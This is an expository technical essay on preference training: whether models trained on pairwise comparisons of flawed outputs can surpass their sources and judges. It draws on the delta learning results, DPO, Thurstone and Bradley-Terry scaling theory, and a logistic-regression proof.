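# Whether pairwise comparisons of flawed outputs can train models beyond their judges

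## The question, and three meanings of "beyond"

Preference training improves a language model, a program that writes text one word at a time, by comparing answers. A judge, either a person or a program, picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. Developers usually use strong answers and a capable judge. The outcome is less clear when both answers are poor or the judge is less capable than the model being trained.

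A model can improve by learning to prefer some answers to others, even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It solves 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. When it learned to imitate answers from a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 75.7%, its score fell to 70.3%, as Geng and Lambert report in *Research in the Wild* (2026). Imitating a still weaker model, Llama 3.2 1B, lowered it to 46.4%, close to the 1B model's own score of 44.4%. But when the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's, its score rose to 81.5%.

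The student is the model being trained, and a source model is one that wrote either of the two answers being compared. The judge is whatever determines which answer is better, whether a person, another model, or a fixed rule. Geng and colleagues used the rule that the larger model's answer wins, so no one had to read the answers to rank them.

### Three ways to train on answers

Each data point in such an experiment is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The pair does not show how much better the chosen answer is (the quality gap) or in what respect, and the chosen answer may well be wrong. Two failed solutions to a maths problem make a good pair if one of them goes wrong later than the other. Preference pairs are attractive because people can often supply relative judgements more easily than expert demonstrations, as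 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate given answers, without using the comparison. It raises the probability that the student will write exactly those words, so the student becomes more like the source, including its faults. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective also does not distinguish serious errors, such as a made-up fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

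The older way of using comparisons takes two steps. Developers first train a reward model to score individual answers, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the student writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This moves the student towards whatever answers the reward model rates highly, even if nobody has ever written such answers. Developers normally penalise the student for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

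Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) to combine the two steps into one, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and the updates are largest for pairs that the student currently ranks in the wrong order. Each pair gives the student a direction to move in rather than a target answer to copy. Faults that both answers share roughly cancel, so the student learns mainly from the difference between them.

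That is why training a model to imitate examples suggests a ceiling on its performance, while training it on comparisons need not. *Llama 2*, Meta's 2023 report on its chat models, says that the performance of a model trained on human-written examples is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators".

A model trained by imitation can sometimes outperform its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, and it played at a level of about 1500. The gain appeared only when the model played its most probable move nearly every time. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most probable move works like a majority vote among them. The researchers prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that instead picks moves at random in the proportions it learned can never beat its best source.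 A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the games. In the GSM8K case, a single source wrote all the imitated answers and gave only its most probable ones, so a majority vote could correct much less.

### Passing the samples

People who say that comparisons can take a student "beyond" its data may mean any of three things. The most modest is that the student ends up better than both answers it saw. Suppose a decent cook tastes two soups, both too salty, and hears that the less salty one is better. At home the cook uses less salt than either. Neither the cook nor the judge needs a fine palate, but the soups have to differ in a way that matters, and the cook has to go further in the same direction.

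Evidence for this claim should come from how much the student's score rises when it trains on the pairs, measured on a test with an answer key. Finishing above both source models is not enough, since in the GSM8K case the student was already 0.3 points above the better one before training on any pairs. Two controls help show what caused the rise. One trains the student to imitate the same chosen answers, and the other trains it on the same pairs with the labels swapped. If the swapped pairs help just as much, the student learned nothing from the ordering.

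A rise that survives both controls does not show where the ability came from. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting good behaviour from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". If so, the pairs may bring out skill that the student already had but seldom used. This hardly matters to someone who wants a better model, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to repeat the process indefinitely.

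### Passing what the judge could produce

A reader who could never write a novel can still say which of two novels is better. A writer who improves by following such judgments may come to write far better books than the reader could. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to use such comparisons for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons between short video clips.

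The claim depends on judging being easier than producing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume this for "many tasks", not all. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer can take as much work as finding it, but add that judging is easier again if the judge also sees an explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that the assumption might often hold because, for many problems, the rule that separates good outputs from bad ones is simpler than the skill of producing good ones, and a learner can pick up a simpler rule from fewer examples.

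Language models have a mixed record as judges. *S2J* (2025) reports that models which solve more problems also judge better. Yet the models it tested misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly, so for those problems judging was harder than solving. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a small model that, when judging its own attempts, struggled to prefer the ones corrected with a user's feedback.

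A proper test of the claim would have the judges do the task themselves and a third party compare their work with the student's. The best-known early success did not include such a test. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on human comparisons of summaries, and their labellers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger. But Reddit users wrote the references, summarizing their own posts, and the labellers wrote none of them. The result shows that the student surpassed some human writers, but the study did not compare it with the judges' own writing.

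Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, come much closer. Their judge was a frozen copy of the student from before training, and it compared short stories two at a time against a list of criteria. The judge's own writing ability is therefore that of the starting model, and human readers preferred the trained student's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. A stricter test would let the judge write many stories and enter only the one it ranked highest, because Motwani and colleagues also found that the starting model's pick from several attempts beats a single attempt.

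### Passing what the judge can tell apart

A parent may easily tell a beginner on the violin from a good amateur, yet hear no difference between a good amateur and a concert soloist. In the boldest meaning of "beyond", that parent's verdicts alone could train a soloist. Many researchers think this is impossible. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human judgement of an agent's actions, made before anyone has seen the consequences, usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes nearly the same limit, that a model cannot improve past the point where its judge can tell better outputs from worse ones.

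Both statements blur the difference between a judge's single verdict and all its verdicts taken together. A judge may be unable to tell two answers apart reliably in any one comparison and still lean slightly the right way over thousands. A parent who picks the soloist 52 times in 100 is a hopeless critic, but those verdicts are still quite useful as data. The claim that a student can surpass what its judge can tell apart in a single verdict is therefore much weaker than the claim that it can surpass what all the verdicts together could reveal. Only the weaker claim looks at all likely from comparisons alone, unless the student brings knowledge of its own.

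In the standard experiment, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies to reward models, researchers train a weak model on correct labels and use it to label preference pairs for a stronger student. A third model, with the same capacity as the student, trains on the correct labels directly and shows how accurate the student might have become. If the student ranks new pairs more accurately than the weak model, it has exceeded its judge's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones. That accuracy has to be measured against an answer key, the result of a game or the verdicts of a much better judge. The weak model's own approval can't serve as the measure, because it can't detect the improvements in question.

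### Three assumptions

All of this leans on three assumptions, and each can fail separately.

One meaning is that the judge's errors average out, which happens when they are random. If each of 101 independent verdicts has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Systematic errors lean the same way each time, so more data only entrenches them. If a fondness for long answers cuts the chance of a right verdict to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the benefit of independent errors for a model trained by imitation. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of facts and erred independently about the rest, and a model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They also warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions.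 Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarising project whose labellers liked summaries copied from the source text. The trained model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results fairly poor.

We cannot tell from disagreement among judges which kind of error they are making. In the 2020 summary study, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Some of the disagreement is noise, and some is probably a real difference in taste.

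Another assumption is that quality can be measured on a single scale. Reward models and DPO commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has one score and the gap between two scores determines the probability that one answer beats the other. But a judge might prefer one summary to a second for its accuracy, the second to a third for its brevity, and the third to the first for its style, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Even without such cycles, a single score can mix qualities that a developer would rather keep separate. For example, length differences accounted for about a third of the advantage that Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model held over its imitation-trained counterpart.

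The last assumption is that the scale holds outside the range the judge compared. Less salt improved the soup, but a cook who keeps reducing it ends up with none. Something similar happens in training. When Motwani and colleagues had the judge score each story against a fixed list of criteria, the scores climbed almost to the maximum, but the stories' win rate against the starting model showed no consistent improvement. Training usually penalizes drift from the starting model to guard against this, but the penalty also limits how far a student can follow a direction that happens to be right. Surpassing the samples depends on this assumption most of all, because a student that writes better than both answers in every pair is outside the range the judge compared.

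## How comparisons become a scale: Thurstone, Bradley and Terry

The single scale of quality used by reward models and DPO comes from the psychology of the 1920s. Psychologists then could relate how heavy an object felt to its weight on a balance, but they had no physical measure for the excellence of handwriting. Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) how to measure such qualities using only judgments that one specimen is better than another.

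### Thurstone's law

Thurstone began with the fact that someone who compares the same two pieces of handwriting on different days will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He concluded that a piece makes a slightly different impression each time. He took the most common value of these impressions as the piece's score, and defined the scale so that the impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In any one comparison, the judge prefers whichever piece makes the better impression at that moment.

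When two pieces have nearly the same score, their bell curves overlap heavily and the worse piece often wins. When the scores lie far apart, it almost never does. The win rate therefore reveals the distance. Write a and b for the scores of A and B, s and t for the standard deviations (the spreads) of their impressions, and r for the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison. Thurstone's law is then

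P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s² + t² − 2rst))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The square root is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. The correlation r can be positive because a judge in a generous mood overrates both pieces, or negative because a very fine piece can make its neighbour look worse.

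As it stands, the law has more unknowns than any experiment can determine, because each new pair brings its own r. Thurstone described five cases that simplify it by degrees. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and gives every item the same spread. With that spread as the unit of measurement,

a − b = √2 × x

where x is the number for which Φ(x) equals the observed win rate. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", although it seems to be the version he used most, according to Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing exam standards.

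Case V goes wrong when some items are harder to judge than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, where the spread in judges' impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, so Case V spaces them equally. But the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, and the wider spread of impressions hides the difference. Thurstone expected this to matter more for English compositions than for simple, uniform materials, and chatbot answers are much more like compositions.

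### Bradley and Terry's version

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula that is easier to handle. Each item has a positive "worth", and the two items in a pair win in proportion to their worths. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, A wins three times in four. With a and b now standing for the logarithms of the worths,

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

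The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, an S-shaped curve much like Φ. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the model for chess in the 1920s, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds at each step are 3 to 1, so each step has a length of ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the two steps multiplies the odds, giving 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. In Thurstone's Case V, a win rate of 75% corresponds to x = 0.674. Two such steps add up to 1.349, and Φ(1.349) is about 0.91, so A should beat C about 91% of the time.

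The two models nearly agree because they differ only in how they assume a judge's impressions vary. Hamilton and colleagues describe a judge whose impression comes from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of those stimuli, Thurstone's model follows, and if it is the strongest one, Bradley and Terry's does. The models' predictions differ noticeably only for badly mismatched items. If five items are ordered so that each beats the next 75% of the time, the weakest should beat the strongest about once in 82 comparisons by Bradley and Terry's formula and once in 290 by Thurstone's. Few data sets contain enough pairs this mismatched to show which model is right.

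Real win rates never fit together as neatly as in the example, so the scores have to be a compromise. Bradley and Terry chose the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A and B meet n times and A wins w of those meetings, the pair contributes

p^w × (1 − p)^(n − w)

where p is the model's probability that A beats B. The product of these terms over all pairs is the likelihood. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for each verdict, the log-probability that the actual winner would win. Training a reward model usually means maximising this same sum, with a neural network supplying the scores.

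*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but nobody compared versions 3 and 4. The procedure for finding each version's worth starts with equal values and repeatedly replaces each value with the version's number of wins, divided by the sum over its comparisons of 1/(its worth + its opponent's worth). Rescaled to add up to 1, the values settle within about ten rounds at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. At that point, each version's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number.

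These worths imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, though no taster had compared the two. The model also adjusts the win rates for pairs that tasters did compare. Version 2 won 80% of its comparisons with version 1, but the model estimates 83% because it includes how both did against the other versions. Bradley's test of fit gives no reason to doubt a single scale here. He adds that the model usually fits food-tasting data, and that when it doesn't, one or more of the products often have a characteristic the others lack.

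### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same too. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how good anything is in absolute terms. Two excellent essays can produce the same win rate as two dreadful ones. Bramley counts this as a strength for comparing exam standards, since a harsh marker and a lenient one may still agree about which script is better.

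Only the gaps between answers' scores enter the calculation, so poor answers are no obstacle in themselves. But a rising score shows at most that a student's answers are getting better, and they may still be bad. Judges also normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not contradict any verdict. An answer that scores 5 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

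The unit of distance comes from the judges' inconsistency. In Case V, it is the spread of their impressions. In the Bradley-Terry model, one unit is the gap at which the better item wins 73% of the time. If a tired judge's impressions spread twice as widely as before, then in Case V an essay that used to win 75% of its comparisons with another now wins 63%. The measured distance between the two essays halves, although neither has changed. The same quality gap can therefore come out smaller on the scale when the judges are less careful.

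If a judge always makes the same choice between two outputs, the comparisons show which one the judge prefers but not by how much. The judge picks A over B every time, whether A is much better or has just one fewer misplaced comma. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons carry information about distances, while noiseless ones give only an order, even in unlimited quantity.

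The loss matters when a decision involves risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Perfectly consistent verdicts can establish that the prize is better than 0 and that 0 is better than losing 10, but not whether the prize is worth more than 10, which determines whether the gamble is worth taking.

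In *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, Adams and Messick report that a critic named Stevens called building a scale from judges' mistakes "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". In his view, the trick was to assume that impressions follow a bell curve, which critics thought nobody could test. Thurstone had argued that the assumption could be tested, because if the scale is sound, distances calculated from one set of comparisons should agree with those calculated from another. In the example above, a 70% win rate in a direct comparison of A with C would be strong evidence against both models.

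Because the scale's unit comes from judges' inconsistency, pairs on which they almost always agree give little information about distance. Thurstone pointed out that observed win rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable guides to distance. By his formula, the margin of error is about three times as large at 99% for the same number of verdicts. The order of the two items is much clearer at 99%, so wide gaps are useful for finding out which answer is better. Measuring how much better it is requires pairs close enough for judges to disagree.

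When an item wins every comparison, raising its score always makes those wins more probable, so no finite score fits best. This happens easily in small samples, since an item that would win 90% of the time in the long run has a 59% chance of winning its first five comparisons. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) discuss the problem in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*.

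The same can happen to whole groups. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the condition that the mathematician Ford found in 1957. Every item has a finite score only if the items can't be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. Bradley imagines the taste test with versions 2 and 3 winning all their comparisons with versions 1 and 4. The data would still show how 2 compares with 3 and 1 with 4, but the gap between the two pairs would be infinite.

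Statisticians often deal with this by setting a maximum score. Wang and colleagues show that if the maximum is exactly at the edge of the true range, the fitted scores are too low for the best items and too high for the worst. A slightly looser limit greatly reduces this bias. This matters in a search for outputs that surpass the rest, because a tight limit shrinks the differences at the top.

If two groups have never met at all, the data cannot determine the gap between them. Suppose teachers compare pupils' essays only within their own class. Raising every score in one class by the same amount, however large, would leave all the verdicts just as probable. Butler and Whelan therefore call the chance that an essay from one class beats an essay from the other "arbitrary". A single comparison across the classes would make the estimated gap infinite, because one class would have won every meeting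 between them. For the gap to be finite, each class needs at least one win over the other.

### When one scale is only an approximation

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula to judges' preferences even though those preferences need not follow it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, training still finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences. The closest model is the one with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

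If no single scale fits, a developer who changes the mix of pairs being compared may get different scores from the same judges with the same opinions. The formula does fit exactly when the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, but its fit is more doubtful when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on artificial data for which they knew the true preferences. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the preferences followed the formula, and by 6.6 points when they did not. More data reduced the error in both cases, but it cannot remove the part that comes from forcing the preferences onto one scale.

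How easily a scale can be learned from a limited number of comparisons depends partly on the margin, the true gap between two scores. A fitted model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

The other is connectivity, which extends Ford's concern about separate groups to models that score answers by their features. Two candidate scoring functions may disagree about the test answers, meaning those on which a developer will use the model. Verdicts can show which function is better if the two also disagree about the training pairs, but no number of verdicts will help if they agree on every training pair. Connectivity is the lowest ratio, across all pairs of candidate functions, of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test answers.

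The researchers combine the two factors in a guarantee. For any gap k, the model's accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose true gap is k or more, minus a penalty. The penalty shrinks as k², connectivity or the amount of data grows. The guarantee includes no term for the absolute quality of the answers. As far as this mathematics goes, a model can learn a scale from pairs of bad answers as well as from pairs of good ones, provided that the gaps are wide and the pairs cover the differences that will matter later.

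The theory gets some support from real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on general instruction-following answers from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Training on SHP gave 78.4% accuracy, against 74.0% for the safety-focused HH-RLHF. SHP had smaller margins, but its connectivity to the test answers was more than four times as high. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, with 82.2%. But PKU-SafeRLHF, which had by far the lowest connectivity, came out slightly ahead of HH-RLHF, and four data sets can show little more than that the theory is plausible.

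### Many weak votes

Pooling independent verdicts can make a scale more accurate than any of its judges. If 25 judges are each right about a pair 60% of the time, the binomial distribution gives about an 85% chance that at least 13 of them, a majority, are right.

One judge could supply all 25 verdicts if the errors were still independent. That is hard to arrange with people because they remember what they have read, as Bramley notes of examiners. Fitting a scale avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody has to judge the same pair 25 times. In the taste test, comparisons of versions 3 and 4 with the other two products took the place of direct comparisons between versions 3 and 4.

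If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 25 is right about 31% of the time. Anyone who knew this could reverse the majority's verdicts and be right about 69% of the time, but they would need an answer key or a better judge to find out.

Shared errors make a majority vote less accurate even when each judge is right more often than not. Suppose that in a fifth of all pairs the worse answer has some feature that fools everyone, such as a confident tone. In the remaining pairs each judge is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is then 60%, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A majority of 25 such judges would be right about 85% of the time if all their errors were independent, but here it is right about 80% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise it above 80%. If the judges shared all their errors, the majority would be right 60% of the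 time, the same as a single judge. The pairs that fool everyone also produce unanimous verdicts, so they look like the most reliable data.

Judges can also differ in what they like. Thurstone warned that his method was safe for a group only if prejudices for or against some part of the specimen did not divide the group. In a small example from Bradley, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet's pork in 1 comparison out of 10, and the other chose it in 7 out of 10. Pooling their verdicts made the three diets look much alike, so a student trained on the pooled verdicts would be aiming at a preference that neither taster held.

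### Beyond the items compared

The scale has no upper limit. If a new essay D beats A three times in four, its score is A's plus ln 3, and a still better essay can score higher than D. The scale can keep extending upwards as long as someone can compare each new item with the ones already on it at least slightly better than chance.

The methods of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry score only the items in the data, so they cannot score an essay that nobody has compared with another. They would also work poorly for the answers in a typical preference data set. Many of these answers appear in only one pair, and any that won would get an infinite score.

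The way out is to score an item by its features. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bradley Terry model*, describes a version by the statistician Springall, in which the logarithm of an item's worth is a weighted sum of measurable properties:

log worth = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The comparisons determine the weights β, and anyone can then score a new item from its properties x. A reward model does much the same, with a neural network in place of the sum, so it can score an answer the student has just written.

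The function may be wrong outside the range of the data. Suppose that essays C, B and A from the earlier example have 300, 400 and 500 words, and that length is the only feature in the model. Each extra hundred words then adds ln 3 to the score. An essay of 2,000 words is 1,500 words longer than A, so the model gives it odds of more than 14 million to 1 of beating A, even if the extra words are padding. A function that rises up to 500 words and falls afterwards would fit the same verdicts equally well.

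In Pukdee and colleagues' terms, the training pairs have no connectivity to essays of 2,000 words. Their guarantee covers a particular set of test answers, but during training the answers that matter are the student's own, which change as it learns.

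## Proofs about learners: when two weak sources point a stronger student the right way

Proofs about the student itself require a simpler learner than a language model, so Geng and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for answering yes-or-no questions by adding up weighted evidence. They prove that a student can improve by learning to prefer one source's answers to another's, even if the student is already more accurate than both.

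### Accuracy as an angle

Suppose a bank describes each loan applicant by d numbers, such as income and age. The numbers are independent of each other, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is at least zero. The theorem assumes that some unknown set of weights gives the right answer for every applicant.

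We can picture a list of d weights as an arrow in d-dimensional space. Doubling all the weights changes none of the answers, so only the arrow's direction affects accuracy. Since the applicants are spread evenly in every direction, a classifier's error rate is the angle between its arrow and the true one, divided by 180 degrees. At 90 degrees it does no better than a coin toss, and at 36 degrees it gets one applicant in five wrong. The proof uses the cosine of this angle, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. The cosine is also how far an arrow of length 1 extends in the true direction.

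The student and the two sources each have their own arrow. Each preference pair contains the better source's answer about an applicant, marked chosen, and the worse source's answer, marked rejected. In some pairs the wrong answer is marked chosen, because the better source is sometimes wrong about an applicant whom the worse source gets right.

Training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the sources agree about an applicant, the two effects cancel. If the better source answers yes and the worse source no, the update adds a small multiple of the applicant's numbers to the student's weights. If the answers are reversed, it subtracts the same amount.

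To find the average update, take one source and average the numbers of all the applicants, counting as zero everyone to whom it answers no. The remaining applicants fill the half of the space that the source's arrow points into, so everything at right angles to the arrow cancels out. The result points along the arrow and has a length of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, whether the source is good or bad. The average update is therefore

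0.4 × (better source's arrow − worse source's arrow)

with both arrows scaled to length 1. If b is the better source's cosine and w the worse source's, the update reaches 0.4 × (b − w) in the true direction. That is a positive number even when both sources do worse than a coin toss.

### When the signal outweighs the errors

A push in the true direction does not guarantee that the student improves, because the update also contains the sources' errors. Let s be the student's cosine, and scale its arrow to length 1 as well. The part of the update that points along this arrow lengthens it without turning it, so only the rest can change the student's accuracy.

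Each arrow has a part that points in the true direction and a sideways part, which is its error. Let e be the overlap (the dot product) between the student's sideways part and the sideways part of the difference between the two sources. Leaving out the factor of 0.4, the update reaches s(b − w) + e along the student's own arrow. Taking that away leaves a turn towards the truth of

(b − w) − s × [s(b − w) + e] = (b − w)(1 − s²) − s × e

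The student therefore begins to improve if

(b − w)(1 − s²) > s × e

The left-hand side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the sources and shrinks as the student improves. The right-hand side is the harm from errors that the update shares with the student. This harm is greatest when the better source errs in the same direction as the student and the worse source errs in the opposite direction.

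Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate, with sources that are 70% and 60% accurate. These accuracies correspond to angles of 36, 54 and 72 degrees, with cosines of about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful signal is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.096, so the student improves as long as e is below 0.119. In the worst case, e would be about 1.03, nearly nine times that limit.

In two dimensions, an arrow can miss the truth only to the left or the right. Suppose the student's arrow is too far left. Training makes it worse if the better source is also too far left and the worse source is too far right, because preferring the better source to the worse one pushes the student further left. The student improves in the other three combinations.

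If the sources' errors are random, they are less likely to line up closely with the student's in a space with more dimensions, because there are more ways to be wrong. In 2,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.02.

The researchers turn this into a corollary about sources drawn at random from all those with the stated accuracies. To make sure that no more than a share δ of such source pairs fails the condition, it is enough that

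d > 1 + 2 ln(4/δ) × [s(√(1 − b²) + √(1 − w²)) / ((b − w)(1 − s²))]²

For δ = 0.1, the expression in square brackets is about 14.8 and the threshold is about 1,600 dimensions. Geng and colleagues give a rounder figure of 2,000. Both figures are conservative because the formula uses a worst-case bound. If we approximate the distribution of e with a bell curve, about 65 dimensions are enough.

In high dimensions, the two sources in this example disagree about roughly 44% of applicants, and the better source is right in only 61% of those cases. So 39% of the pairs that affect the student push it towards a wrong answer. The student is 80% accurate, which is better than the labels it learns from, but it can still improve because the wrong pushes mostly cancel one another.

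### Why too much training hurts

The condition only guarantees that the student starts to improve. With more training, the update's sideways part builds up along with the useful part. If all the errors are at right angles to one another, the student in the example peaks at 80.2%. It falls back to 80% after about twice as much training as it took to reach the peak, and with unlimited training it sinks towards 57%, below both sources. By then its original weights have little effect, and its arrow points almost exactly along the difference between the sources.

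In their proof, Geng and colleagues therefore stop training early, within what they call a "sweet spot". They also use small steps and average each update over a batch of applicants that grows in proportion to d, so that chance variation does not outweigh the signal. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the square of the margin by which the signal exceeds the errors.

DPO's updates shrink once the student ranks a pair correctly, which partly limits how far training pushes the student. The simplified training in the logistic-regression proof lacks this limit, and its updates are just as large after the student has learned what it can from a pair as before.

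### Errors the sources share

The corollary assumes random errors, which makes the result easy to prove but also makes imitation look better than it did in the GSM8K experiment. If the student in the example imitated the 70% source and stopped at the best moment, it would reach 81.8%, compared with 80.2% from the pairs. The 70% source is a weaker classifier than the student, but it is still useful because its errors are independent of the student's. Training on the pairs makes that signal less reliable by adding the worse source's errors. The corollary shows that training on pairs can work, but it doesn't explain why pairs help where imitation hurts.

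A better explanation is that the sources and the student share their errors. Suppose all three arrows lean the same way from the truth, the student by 36 degrees, the better source by 54 and the worse source by 72. Imitating the better source steadily lowers the student's accuracy from 80% to 70%. But the difference between the sources points 27 degrees to the other side of the truth, so training on it turns the student's arrow through the truth and on to that angle, where the student is 85% accurate. Subtracting the worse source removes most of the error that the two sources share.

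This case satisfies the theorem's condition, which allows any relation between the errors. It is probably also closer to the language-model experiments, in which the sources were models of different sizes from one family. However, if the student shares a mistake with the better source but not with the worse one, training on the pairs reinforces that mistake.

Independent errors help more when there are many sources. If a hundred different source pairs, each with one source that is 70% accurate and one that is 60% accurate, contributed equally and all their errors were unrelated, the student in the example could reach about 88% accuracy.

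The theorem also assumes that the labels always favour the source that is better on average, so it doesn't cover the mistakes a judge would make when reading the answers. If a judge reversed a quarter of the labels at random, the average update would be half as large but keep the same direction. A judge who consistently favoured high incomes, for example, would turn the update towards income.

### The ratio of two sources

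Logistic regression has only two possible answers to each question, while a language model can produce countless texts. A different result covers language models and shows how far the ideal student moves as well as the direction. It applies when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, which is the case where Pukdee and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly.

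Let C(A) be the probability that the source of chosen answers writes answer A, and R(A) the probability that the source of rejected answers does. A pair with A chosen and B rejected occurs with probability C(A) × R(B), and the reverse pair with probability C(B) × R(A). Given that A and B have met, the odds that A is the chosen one are

[C(A) / R(A)] ÷ [C(B) / R(B)]

In the Bradley-Terry model, these odds equal exp(score of A − score of B). The score of A is therefore ln(C(A)/R(A)), plus a constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. An answer scores highly if the chosen source writes it much more often than the rejected source does, even if both rarely write it.

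The next step is to work out what a student does with such scores. A setting called beta (β) determines how heavily training penalises the student for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on the known formula for the best balance between a high score and a small penalty:

new probability of A = starting probability of A × exp(score of A / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to calculate for a language model because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. DPO can therefore use β × ln(new probability / starting probability) as an answer's score and fit the Bradley-Terry model by adjusting the student directly.

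Putting the two results together gives

new probability of A ∝ starting probability of A × (C(A) / R(A))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The ideal student multiplies its own probabilities by the ratio of the two sources, raised to the power 1/β. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove the same formula directly from DPO's training objective, without assuming that the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

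Suppose that answers to maths problems differ only in whether they end by checking the arithmetic. The check appears in 60% of chosen answers, 40% of rejected answers and 80% of the student's own. A student that imitated the chosen answers would fall to 60%. In the formula, the ratio is 60/40 for answers with a check and 40/60 for answers without one, so with β = 1 the odds of a check rise by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 0.667 = 2.25. The student's odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1, so it checks 90% of the time, far more often than either source.

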